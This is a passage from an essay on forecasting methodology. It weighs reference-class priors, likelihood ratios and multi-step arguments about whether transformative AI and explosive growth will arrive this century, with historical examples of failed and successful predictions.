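Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, which has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to the record. The chance of AGI by 2036 then falls from 20% to 16/379, or about 4%.

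He chose this number by looking at several reference classes. One was technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop, for which he listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. He considered all such arguments weak and accepted any value from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

Under this formula, a few decades of failure do not rule out early success. If N is 300, 64 failures lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, whereas 3,000 failures would lower it to 1 in 3,300. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a very low probability therefore cannot be basing it mainly on the failures so far. They must have thought, before taking those failures into account, that the task would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

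Davidson's central estimate for 2036 also depended on what he counted. It was 4% if he counted years, 8% if he counted the work of researchers, and 15% if he counted computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly. He combined these estimates, allowed for some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%).

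A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework "useless" because AI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson had partly answered this by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. In that model, the yearly chance of success started much lower than in his main model, but after a few decades the estimates were within a factor of two of each other. The commenter is right that the result depends heavily on a subjective choice, as Davidson stressed.

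A more serious limitation is that the framework doesn't account for how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now makes them too low, because AI has since made major advances in mathematics and begun helping to build its successors. The formula's only new input is a few more years without AGI, which barely changes its output. The 8% is best read as the estimate a careful person might have made in 2021 without knowing anything about the technology.

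### What Karnofsky's priors require

Karnofsky used Davidson's estimates in his essay on the burden of proof, but his own forecasts were higher. He put the chance that AI could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also compared several priors that could explain the "too wild" reaction.

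If the objection is that researchers have tried and failed for decades, Davidson's 20% by 2100 is a suitable prior. Raising it to two-thirds takes a likelihood ratio of 8. For 2036, a ratio of only about 1.3 would close the gap between the two men's estimates.

Another possible reason for a low starting probability is that the world economy does not change that fast. Karnofsky found this reasonable, and it made him especially doubtful about transformative AI by 2036. But he thought the longer record of accelerating growth made the objection much weaker for the century as a whole. He also concluded that the complaint that people have overhyped AI before did not justify a heavy burden of proof.

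The heaviest burden of proof comes from the argument that our century is unlikely to be the most important one. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky raised it to 1 in 1,000 by supposing a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100 centuries.

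His estimate of 15–30% for this century combines three probabilities. He started with the two-thirds chance of transformative AI. If it arrived, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans would cease to be the main force in world events, and then a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying the first two numbers gives about 33%, and including the third gives about 17%.

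Karnofsky was also suspicious of any habit of thought that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they were not in it. But as with past transitions, a rule that fails in one century out of a thousand might still be a good rule. A better reason to doubt the reaction that such claims are "too wild" is that they require different amounts of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 8 is enough for the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century, while the claim that this is the most important century needs a ratio in the hundreds. Someone who calls both claims "too wild" may be demanding as much evidence for the first as the second requires.

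Growth in the world economy has not sped up since Karnofsky wrote, so that objection is as strong as it was then. But AI's progress in research now makes his estimate of "more than 10%" by 2036 look cautious.

### MacAskill's case for a tiny prior

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a time when our choices will decide whether humanity survives its most dangerous period. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defined this as the claim that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live, and argued that it is probably false. He measured the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later.

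For the prior, MacAskill assumed that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all those people. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising that second chance to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of over 10 million. For comparison, he noted that a well-run medical trial whose result is just statistically significant has a ratio of about 3.

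MacAskill found the claim "fishy" as well as improbable. If an argument concludes that we live at the most influential time ever, it is more likely that the argument contains a mistake than that its conclusion is true, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order was probably never shuffled. The same reasoning applies to Laplace's white ball.

People have long thought their own time was decisive. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill guessed in a 2019 post that in at least one of the past 100 centuries, people would have had what looked like strong evidence that they lived at the hinge of history. If so, such evidence is at most about 100 times as likely to appear at the hinge of history as at other times.

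This argument about false alarms is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on guesses about the size of the future. The tiny prior is much harder to defend, as MacAskill's own discussion of economic growth shows. If the economy grew at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as ours can therefore occupy only a small part of a long future. MacAskill concluded that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling in the 10,000 years around us. Spreading 10% evenly over those 100 centuries gives this century 0.1%.

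So one uncontroversial fact about the present raises the estimate from 1 in 100 million or less to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill accepted that such facts should move us a long way from the prior, but replied that they give no reason to choose this century over others in the next few millennia. His final estimate in 2019 was 0.1% to 1%, which he called "very unstable".

### Ord's prior and Mogensen's reply

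Ord objected to spreading the prior evenly over the whole future. Some events, such as extinction or one group permanently imposing its values, cannot happen later if they have already happened, so the chance that a given century contains the event should decline over time. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century after 2,000 centuries without such an event. Counting people instead of centuries gives about 1 in 20. He preferred a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

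MacAskill replied that this method gives wrong answers for other superlatives. The first person to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions were still to come. And if exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where the total number of people is radically uncertain or an early event prevents later ones, not for ordinary superlatives when the total is known. Another commenter on MacAskill's post drew a similar distinction between the first year in which someone is named Steve, which probably comes early, and the year with the most Steves, which could come at any time.

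Ord also admitted the weakness that his prior implies the event should already have happened, since Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without it. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in Ord's prior and in one that made a long wait likely would, after 2,000 centuries without the event, have almost no confidence left in Ord's.

Davidson's first-trial probability can fix most of this problem. We again divide the people who have lived so far into 20 equal blocks, but set the chance of the event in the first block at 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 2. The chance of getting through all 20 blocks without the event is then 19/39, or 49%, so the record is unsurprising. The chance for the next block is 1 in 40, which is half of Ord's 5% but still far above MacAskill's starting point. This calculation assumes that the risk depends on the number of people, which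 no one has shown.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found a different problem. Parfit thought this time was critical because humanity might soon die out, but MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. If the length of the future is uncertain, we have to average the prior over the possible lengths. The correct prior is then the expected value of 1/N, where N is the number of periods to come, and this can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N.

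Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain. The prior that this century is the most influential of those remaining should then be 10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000,000, or just over 10%, because if this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential. Dividing 1 by the expected number of remaining centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a prior of roughly 1 in 900,000. Mogensen calculated that a 10% chance of ours being the last generation would raise MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million trillion by at least 13 orders of magnitude.

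MacAskill can still defend a very low prior for the combined claim that we are extremely influential and have an enormous future ahead, but he cannot use that prior against someone who warns only that the future may be short. A sceptic needs evidence about the dangers to reject that warning, because assuming a long future already assumes the warning is wrong.

MacAskill's second argument was that influence has been rising. An educated European in 1600 knew too little about science, and held too many moral beliefs we now reject, to improve the distant future reliably, so it would have been better to pass resources on to us. By the same reasoning, our descendants will know more than we do. Mogensen replied that the comparison depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing, and that if the returns on both have risen together, the trend gives no reason to wait. MacAskill's argument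 is about who can do the most good. It does not make radical change less likely, and the growth of knowledge it relies on could make such change more likely.

MacAskill has since moved away from this outside view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reasoning about causes had predicted COVID-19, solar power and AI better than assuming continuity had, though he had checked this only informally and superforecasters did not share his views on AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are unusual because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If trials are counted by research effort, those years would contain far more of them than earlier decades did. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If so, a prior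 per calendar century would be a poor guide to those years.

### A huge change need not be the most important one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a simpler objection to Karnofsky's framing. "Transformative AI will arrive this century" and "this is the most important century" are very different claims. If AI brings a change as large as the industrial revolution, several equally large changes might follow in later centuries. The number of later changes matters a great deal to whether this century is the most important, but it has little effect on what people should do now.

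Suppose the chance of transformative AI this century is two-thirds, as Karnofsky thought, and nine changes of similar importance will each come in a later century. The chance that this century's change is the most important of the ten is then only about 7%, but the chance of transformative AI this century is still two-thirds. Karnofsky agreed that the two claims are different, and replied that AI might speed up history so much that many of the later changes would happen this century too.

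Ngo's distinction means that the tiny priors apply only to the claim that ours is the most important century. Only one century can be the most important, so the prior for that claim shrinks as the future gets longer. A longer future gives no reason to lower the prior for a transition in our century, because any number of centuries can contain one. A sceptic about radical change has to rely on the record of past transitions instead, and the lowest estimate from that record was 0.1%, which comes from counting a century of foragers as equivalent to our own.

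## How much a first-principles argument should change the estimate

Counting past transitions gave starting probabilities from 0.1% to 25% that another will occur in the coming century. Suppose someone starts with one of these figures, reads an argument like Shulman's, looks hard for a mistake and can't find one. How much they should raise their estimate depends on how often the same search would find no mistake in an argument for a false conclusion.

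### How often bad arguments look sound

The likelihood ratio of an argument is:

P(it looks sound, if the conclusion is true) / P(it looks sound, if the conclusion is false)

Suppose one in five arguments for false conclusions of this kind survives scrutiny. If every argument for a true conclusion survives, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, which is the highest it can be. If three in five arguments for true conclusions survive, it is 3. A ratio of 5 raises a prior of 0.1% to 0.5%, a prior of 2% to about 9%, and a prior of 25% to about 63%.

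Nobody has measured how often bad arguments about radical change survive scrutiny, and the rate depends on who is checking. If a physicist catches 99% of the bad arguments in physics, failing to find a flaw in one is evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of up to 100, while the ratio is close to 1 for a layperson who misses nearly all of them.

People also tend to hear the arguments that have already persuaded someone. Suppose ten writers independently argue for the same false conclusion, and each has a one in five chance of producing an argument that survives scrutiny. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A reader who learns only that a persuasive argument exists therefore has evidence for the conclusion with a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.89, or about 1.12.

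Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets, in the essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", first posted in 2013. He found Velikovsky convincing, then found the critics just as convincing, and then was won over again by the replies to the critics. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he decided to ignore how persuasive they seemed and keep his prior that the specialists were probably right.

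This policy amounts to using a likelihood ratio of 1, which is correct for a reader who finds false arguments as convincing as true ones. Alexander applied it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and he was glad that some people don't follow it, because new ideas need someone to take them seriously. The policy works less well for predictions of radical change. Readers can defer to specialists on ancient history, but no profession has a record of judging predicted transformations of the world economy. A reader who ignores all arguments is also left with a prior that depends heavily on the chosen starting date.

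In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Matthews describes deferring to the wrong people. At a 2015 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, Matthews was dismayed by how much attention went to AI risk. If AI were such a big deal, Matthews reasoned, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Matthews now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than they seemed, or less interested in trying. Matthews still views forecasts of 30% annual growth with "extreme skepticism" but no longer dismisses them outright.

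### The chance that the argument is mistaken

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approached the same problem from the other end, by asking how far to trust a calculation that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A report may put the chance at one in a billion, but that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

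P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Some errors are mistakes in calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. Other errors are in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of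 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had neglected the behaviour of one form of lithium.

Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't account for the extra heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered, so checking his steps could not have revealed the mistake. First-principles arguments about the future are especially prone to this kind of error. The classical economists' case against lasting growth failed in a similar way.

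The formula can greatly reduce the effect of an argument for radical change. Suppose an argument would make explosive growth 90% likely if it were sound. A reader who thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and that explosive growth has a 1% chance otherwise, should put the overall probability of explosive growth at 0.9 × 10% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 10%.

But P(A) has an upper limit. If a sound argument would guarantee its conclusion, the argument cannot be more likely to be sound than the conclusion is to be true. Someone who moves from 0.1% to 0.5% must therefore think it at least 99.5% likely that the argument contains a mistake, despite having failed to find one. A reader who judges the premises 20% likely to be true together has contradicted that estimate, and must give up either the low prior or the confidence in the premises. Much of the dispute is over which to give up.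 Thorstad, who demands many excellent reasons for the singularity hypothesis, would doubt the premises, while Karnofsky would sooner revise the prior.

Doubt about arguments also weakens confident scepticism, because it raises very low estimates for the same reason that it lowers very high ones, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose a sceptic argues that a transformation has a one in a million chance. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of the transformation in that case, the overall probability is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the sceptic's figure. Mogensen similarly raised MacAskill's tiny prior that we live at the hinge of history by allowing for a short future.

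Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take the one-in-a-billion estimate at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about one in ten million. Such doubt barely changes middling estimates but can greatly change extreme ones, which is a practical reason to be suspicious of anyone who gives radical change a probability very close to 0 or 1.

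### Long chains of premises

An argument with many premises can go wrong in many places. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed around 30 steps to show that the machine would not destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculated that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall, far above the analysis's own risk estimate of less than two in a billion per year. The probability that every premise is true falls much faster when each one is less certain. Ten premises that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only a 35% chance of all being true.

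Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, turned this reasoning against predictions of radical change. They were writing for an essay contest that defined AGI as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean AI already deployed at scale by 2043. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

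| Condition | Probability | All conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| AI equal to one worker costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
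| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest number comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by at most a factor of about 100 within 15 years, so AI would probably have to run on much less computation than a brain uses. They still expected "stunning advancements" in AI within 20 years and thought transformative AGI much more likely after 2043.

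They also anticipated the obvious objection, writing that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". The dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* shows how badly this can mislead. A claim with a true probability of 90% can be split into 24 linked claims. Someone who treats them as independent and gives each a generous-sounding 95% will arrive at only 29%. To reach 90% this way, they would have to give each claim about 99.6%.

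In the discussion under the dialogue, one participant defends the multiplication rule, which is a theorem of probability. The participant says the mistakes are treating optional steps as necessary and estimating later steps without imagining how much we would have learned from the success of the earlier ones.

Multiplying the chances of several conditions can give far too low an estimate if the forecaster doesn't learn from the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AGI is equally likely to be easy, so that each of ten conditions has a 95% chance, or hard, so that each has a 30% chance. Each condition on its own has a 62.5% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.9%. The correct answer is about 30%, because there is a 50% chance that AGI is easy and, if it is, a 60% chance that all ten conditions hold. A careful forecaster would give the first condition 62.5%, raise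 the second to 79% because the first success suggests that AGI is easy, and reach nearly 95% by the tenth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did estimate each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones held. For instance, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does and face a higher risk of war. This fairly answers the crudest version of the objection. It is harder to know whether they adjusted enough, because they put the chance of meeting the first three conditions at only 3.8%, so a world that had met them would already have surprised them greatly.

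They also list several factors as separate hurdles even though these can make up for one another. If AI needs very little computing power, the world may not need many more chips, and if AI would otherwise arrive by 2035, a war that delays it by five years doesn't matter. If five independent quantities each vary symmetrically around their averages, all five will be above average only about 3% of the time, but their sum will be above average half the time. When factors can offset one another, a forecaster should estimate something closer to the sum.

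AI's recent contributions to mathematics and to AI research are a reason to raise the early estimates. Raising each of the first four conditions to 80% and leaving the others unchanged would bring the overall probability to about 7%. The chance that the whole approach is flawed matters as much. The contest's judges had probabilities from about 10% to 45%. A reader who thinks the ten-step framework has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and who would believe 25% if it were, should arrive at about 5%, 13 times the published figure.

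Advocates of radical change rely on arguments with many steps too. In the dialogue, the character who raises the fallacy is answering a pessimist, who says that an AI's good behaviour would have to survive two dozen changes at once as it became more powerful than people. Shulman's argument also needs several conditions to hold, and describing them as a single story can make them look more probable together than they are.

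### Bold predictions and confident dismissals

Both sides cite past predictions that went wrong. Sceptics about AI most often mention failures from the field's early years. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read several histories of AI, tracked down many of the original predictions, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

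These researchers had seen computers play games and solve abstract mathematical problems. Some reasoned that a program which mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. This first-principles argument had a false premise, since a machine can play superb chess and be unable to do almost anything else.

Past predictions about human-level AI were better than their reputation. The most notorious one, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article. The article attributed it to Minsky, who vehemently denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or near the field, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also found that the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs that imitated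 specialists' decisions in narrow fields. So the common complaint that people have predicted human-level AI every decade since the 1950s combines different claims.

Sceptics of that period could be right about the timing for the wrong reasons. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic ruled out machine intelligence, but he did not explain why it did not also rule out human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But although Dreyfus often wrote about what "digital computers" could not do, his arguments applied to the programming methods of the time and gave little guidance about what computers would do once researchers used other methods.

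In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death during the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people that decade. Ehrlich had good evidence that population was growing faster than ever, and India had recently needed huge grain imports after two droughts. But his premise that food production could not keep up was weak. High-yielding wheat had already transformed harvests in Mexico, and in 1968 India harvested a far larger wheat crop than ever before.

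The favourite example on the other side is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power in a speech in September 1933. Badash (1986) gives the full wording, in which Rutherford called it "moonshine" to think of using atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available. Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a New Zealand newspaper report from two days later, left out that qualification and said experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine.

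Rutherford had a strong case against the known method. Physicists were firing positively charged particles at atomic nuclei, which are also positively charged and repel them. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, even fast particles hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries, and Einstein compared the method to shooting at birds in the dark where there are few birds. But a neutron has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. On 12 September 1933, after reading about Rutherford's speech, the physicist Leo Szilard realized that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could spread by itself.

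American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, which dates the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942, is too generous in crediting Szilard's concept with working the first time anyone tried it. Szilard knew of no element that would do what he needed, and the patent he began in 1934 relied partly on multiple-neutron particles that nobody had observed. One of the reactions he suggested would have consumed energy. Ignoring the patent in 1935 would have been reasonable. Chemists in Berlin discovered the missing piece, fission (the splitting of uranium nuclei), in late 1938. Even then, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%.

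Rutherford was right about the method he discussed, but his argument was a poor basis for forecasting the next ten years because it covered only one route to atomic power. Szilard had found another, though in 1933 he had no evidence that the material it required existed. Someone following both men could reasonably have given atomic power a low probability in 1935 and a much higher one in 1939.

The critics of powered flight had less excuse. Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any form of air travel except ballooning. That same year, the American scientist Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. In the early 1900s, the astronomer Simon Newcomb correctly pointed out that as a flying machine of a given shape gets larger, its weight grows faster than its wing area. This limits the size of aircraft made from given materials, but it doesn't show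 that an aircraft large enough for one person would exceed that limit. In October 1903, after Langley's full-size machine had fallen into the Potomac River, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers, who had already made hundreds of controlled glider flights, flew a powered aircraft that December. Even Wilbur Wright later recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years.

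### Why famous cases give no success rate

We can't estimate how often such predictions come true by counting the hits and misses in lists like this one, because the lists include only memorable cases. People remember Ehrlich because he was spectacularly wrong and Szilard because he turned out to be right, but nobody keeps a list of physicists whose schemes for atomic power were forgettable. A hundred famous failures might come from 200 predictions or from 100,000, and we can't tell which from the list.

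A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose historians collected every first-principles prediction of radical change from a set of old journals and found 1,000, of which 20 came true. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes then looked for flaws and found none in 16 of the 20 true predictions and 196 of the 980 false ones. So 80% of the true predictions and 20% of the false ones survived review, which gives survival a likelihood ratio of 4. About 8% of the surviving predictions came true. A popular book about the same period might describe 16 predictions that came true and 16 that failed, and its readers might conclude that such arguments are right half the time.

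No study of this kind exists for arguments about radical change, and one would be hard to do well. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that most people who argue about their accuracy just list a few examples that suit them. Larger collections had other problems, including forecasts too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise, but a 1964 forecast that the year 2000 would have "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" might be true or false depending on whether a chess computer counts.

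Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence and bad for someone who claimed 90%. Muehlhauser adds that a high score means little without a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, because anyone can be accurate by making easy predictions. He found no study that avoided these problems and covered a large and varied set of long-range forecasts.

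A fair sample would include obscure predictions as well as famous ones, chosen by a rule that did not depend on their outcomes. Each prediction would need a clear claim, a date and a probability. Measuring the strength of the arguments would also require a record of the reasons people gave, and reviewers who could judge those reasons without knowing what happened. For famous cases, finding such reviewers may be impossible.

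Choosing which people to count is as tricky as choosing which predictions to count. Matthews now puts more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI over a decade ago, partly because some of them have made good forecasts since. In 2024, for example, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026, and actual spending is heading for $650–700 billion. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of technological optimists that formed around 1990, as an example of speculation that went badly. But the two groups overlap. Muehlhauser notes that Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of taking AI risk seriously, was a frequent contributor to the Extropians' mailing list. Critics and admirers could therefore disagree about whether to count him among the failures or the successes.

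These forecasters have recently been right about how fast AI would improve, which makes their views on that question more credible. Nobody has yet been able to check whether they are equally good at predicting what a very capable AI would do to the economy.

### The charge that "AI is different"

A more fundamental complaint is that no record could count against the case for radical change, because its advocates can always say that this time is different. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that most arguments for catastrophic risk from AI rest on the premise that "AI is different", and that this premise is philosophical and "self-sealing". When sceptics point to historical cases, advocates reply that superintelligence lies outside any reference class. If sceptics then name an obstacle, advocates say that enough intelligence would find a way around it. And because the future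 system is so loosely specified, advocates can suppose that it differs from today's in whatever way supports their argument. AgentMa thinks this explains how well-informed people can assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 from the same facts.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They expected the pair's book to be full of evidence and found that it was not. They have a stake in this, since their company builds AI and critics tell them their work will destroy the world. But they don't oppose first-principles arguments in general, and two of them wrote the paper that put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

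The complaint is correct about some versions of the premise. A person who would have held the same view whatever happened is using a likelihood ratio of 1 for every observation. So if slow progress would not have lowered their confidence, fast progress can't raise it, which advocates sometimes miss. "A superintelligence would find a way" has the same fault as the reply Yudkowsky's Believer gave about brains.

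But AI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that people can check. One version of the premise is that AI could do the work of researchers and other workers, so a richer economy could build more workers. Electricity and television could not do that. Vivek S replied under AgentMa's post that AI has a much clearer mechanism for automating mental work than any of those technologies had, which makes their history less relevant. If AI systems did most AI research for several years and progress did not speed up, the case for an intelligence explosion would be much weaker. Estimates like Tadepalli's are early attempts at such a test. AgentMa argues that AI is not yet improving itself, noting that no firm fires its programmers to buy more computing power. If firms began to do that, it would be evidence that AI is improving itself.

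AgentMa also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people with no archives should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system. But explaining an event can be harder than predicting it. Someone who sees a lit match fall into dry straw can predict a fire, while an investigator who arrives the next day may never find out what started it. The comparison with historians is therefore a stronger objection to detailed scenarios than to broad claims about a strong cause.

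The charge applies to some sceptics as well. A commenter that described itself as an AI agent replied to the original posting of *But AI is Different*, arguing that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as taking it out of one. Also, no evidence could count against "AI is just another technology" if its defenders treat each new ability as one more thing that machines can do. Both sides could answer the charge by stating in advance what would change their minds.

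### What makes an argument stronger evidence

An argument has a higher likelihood ratio the harder it would have been to make if its conclusion were false. Cleverness and detail alone do not raise the ratio. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a 2026 critique of forecasts that AGI is near, compares the models behind those forecasts to budgets for railway projects, in which supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions until they get the result they want. A model that can produce any answer will survive scrutiny whether or not its conclusion is true.

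Successful intermediate predictions should raise the estimate, provided that they would have been less likely to come true if the conclusion were false. Suppose an argument implies three intermediate events that are otherwise independent, each with an 80% chance if the conclusion is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If all three happen, their combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Together with a ratio of 5 for surviving scrutiny, this raises a 2% prior to about 45%, and a 0.1% prior to about 4%.

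Many of the predictions people cite distinguish the hypotheses less well. We would expect rapid progress on programming tests before an intelligence explosion, but also if AI were about to level off somewhat above its present ability. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* adds that computers can check programming answers automatically, so progress there may not carry over to other work. AI's advances in mathematics have the same limitation.

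Independent arguments for a conclusion multiply in strength, as the testimony of Price's independent witnesses does. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider that used three arguments, each covering the case in which the one before it failed. Physicists had good reason to think that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced such black holes, which would have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If black holes were both stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter.

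The arguments for explosive growth are less independent than they seem. Shulman reasons from the physics of brains and machines, Davidson from the history of population and ideas, and Erdil and Besiroglu from a model of investment. Their agreement is some evidence, because a mistake about economic history would not affect the argument from physics. But all three arguments assume that AI can replace people in most kinds of work, and if that is wrong, they all fail. Multiplying three likelihood ratios of 5 to get 125 would count that shared premise three times.

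Seeing a mechanism work is often the strongest support for a first-principles argument, because the argument then relies on one less premise that might be wrong. The discovery of fission supported Szilard's idea more than any improvement to his patent could have, and Langley's model disproved the claim that no powered machine heavier than air could fly. How much a demonstration proves depends on how much of the mechanism it includes. Langley's model flew without a pilot, but the larger machine he built to carry one crashed.

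By this standard, part of the argument for radical change is now much stronger than it was when Good made it, because AI systems already do some of the research that improves their successors. Other parts have only small precedents. Robots work in factories that make robots, but people still mine the metal, build the power stations and repair the machines, so nobody has yet seen how quickly an economy could grow without human labor.

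## How forecasters who favour the status quo have done

Researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts about ordinary events, and in those records, predicting that little will change is hard to beat. Nobody has measured how often predictions of radical change come true.

### Why "no change" scores well

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts whose work involved forecasting to predict inflation, elections, wars and much else, then compared their predictions with what happened. He collected about 29,000 predictions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). According to Gardner and Tetlock (2011) in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

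The experts who did better, whom Tetlock called "foxes", drew on many sources and methods, often said "maybe", and sometimes beat the simple rule. The "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, were quicker to call things certain or impossible, and did worse than chance. Someone with a single grand theory of how technology will transform the world resembles a hedgehog, as does someone who is certain that it won't.

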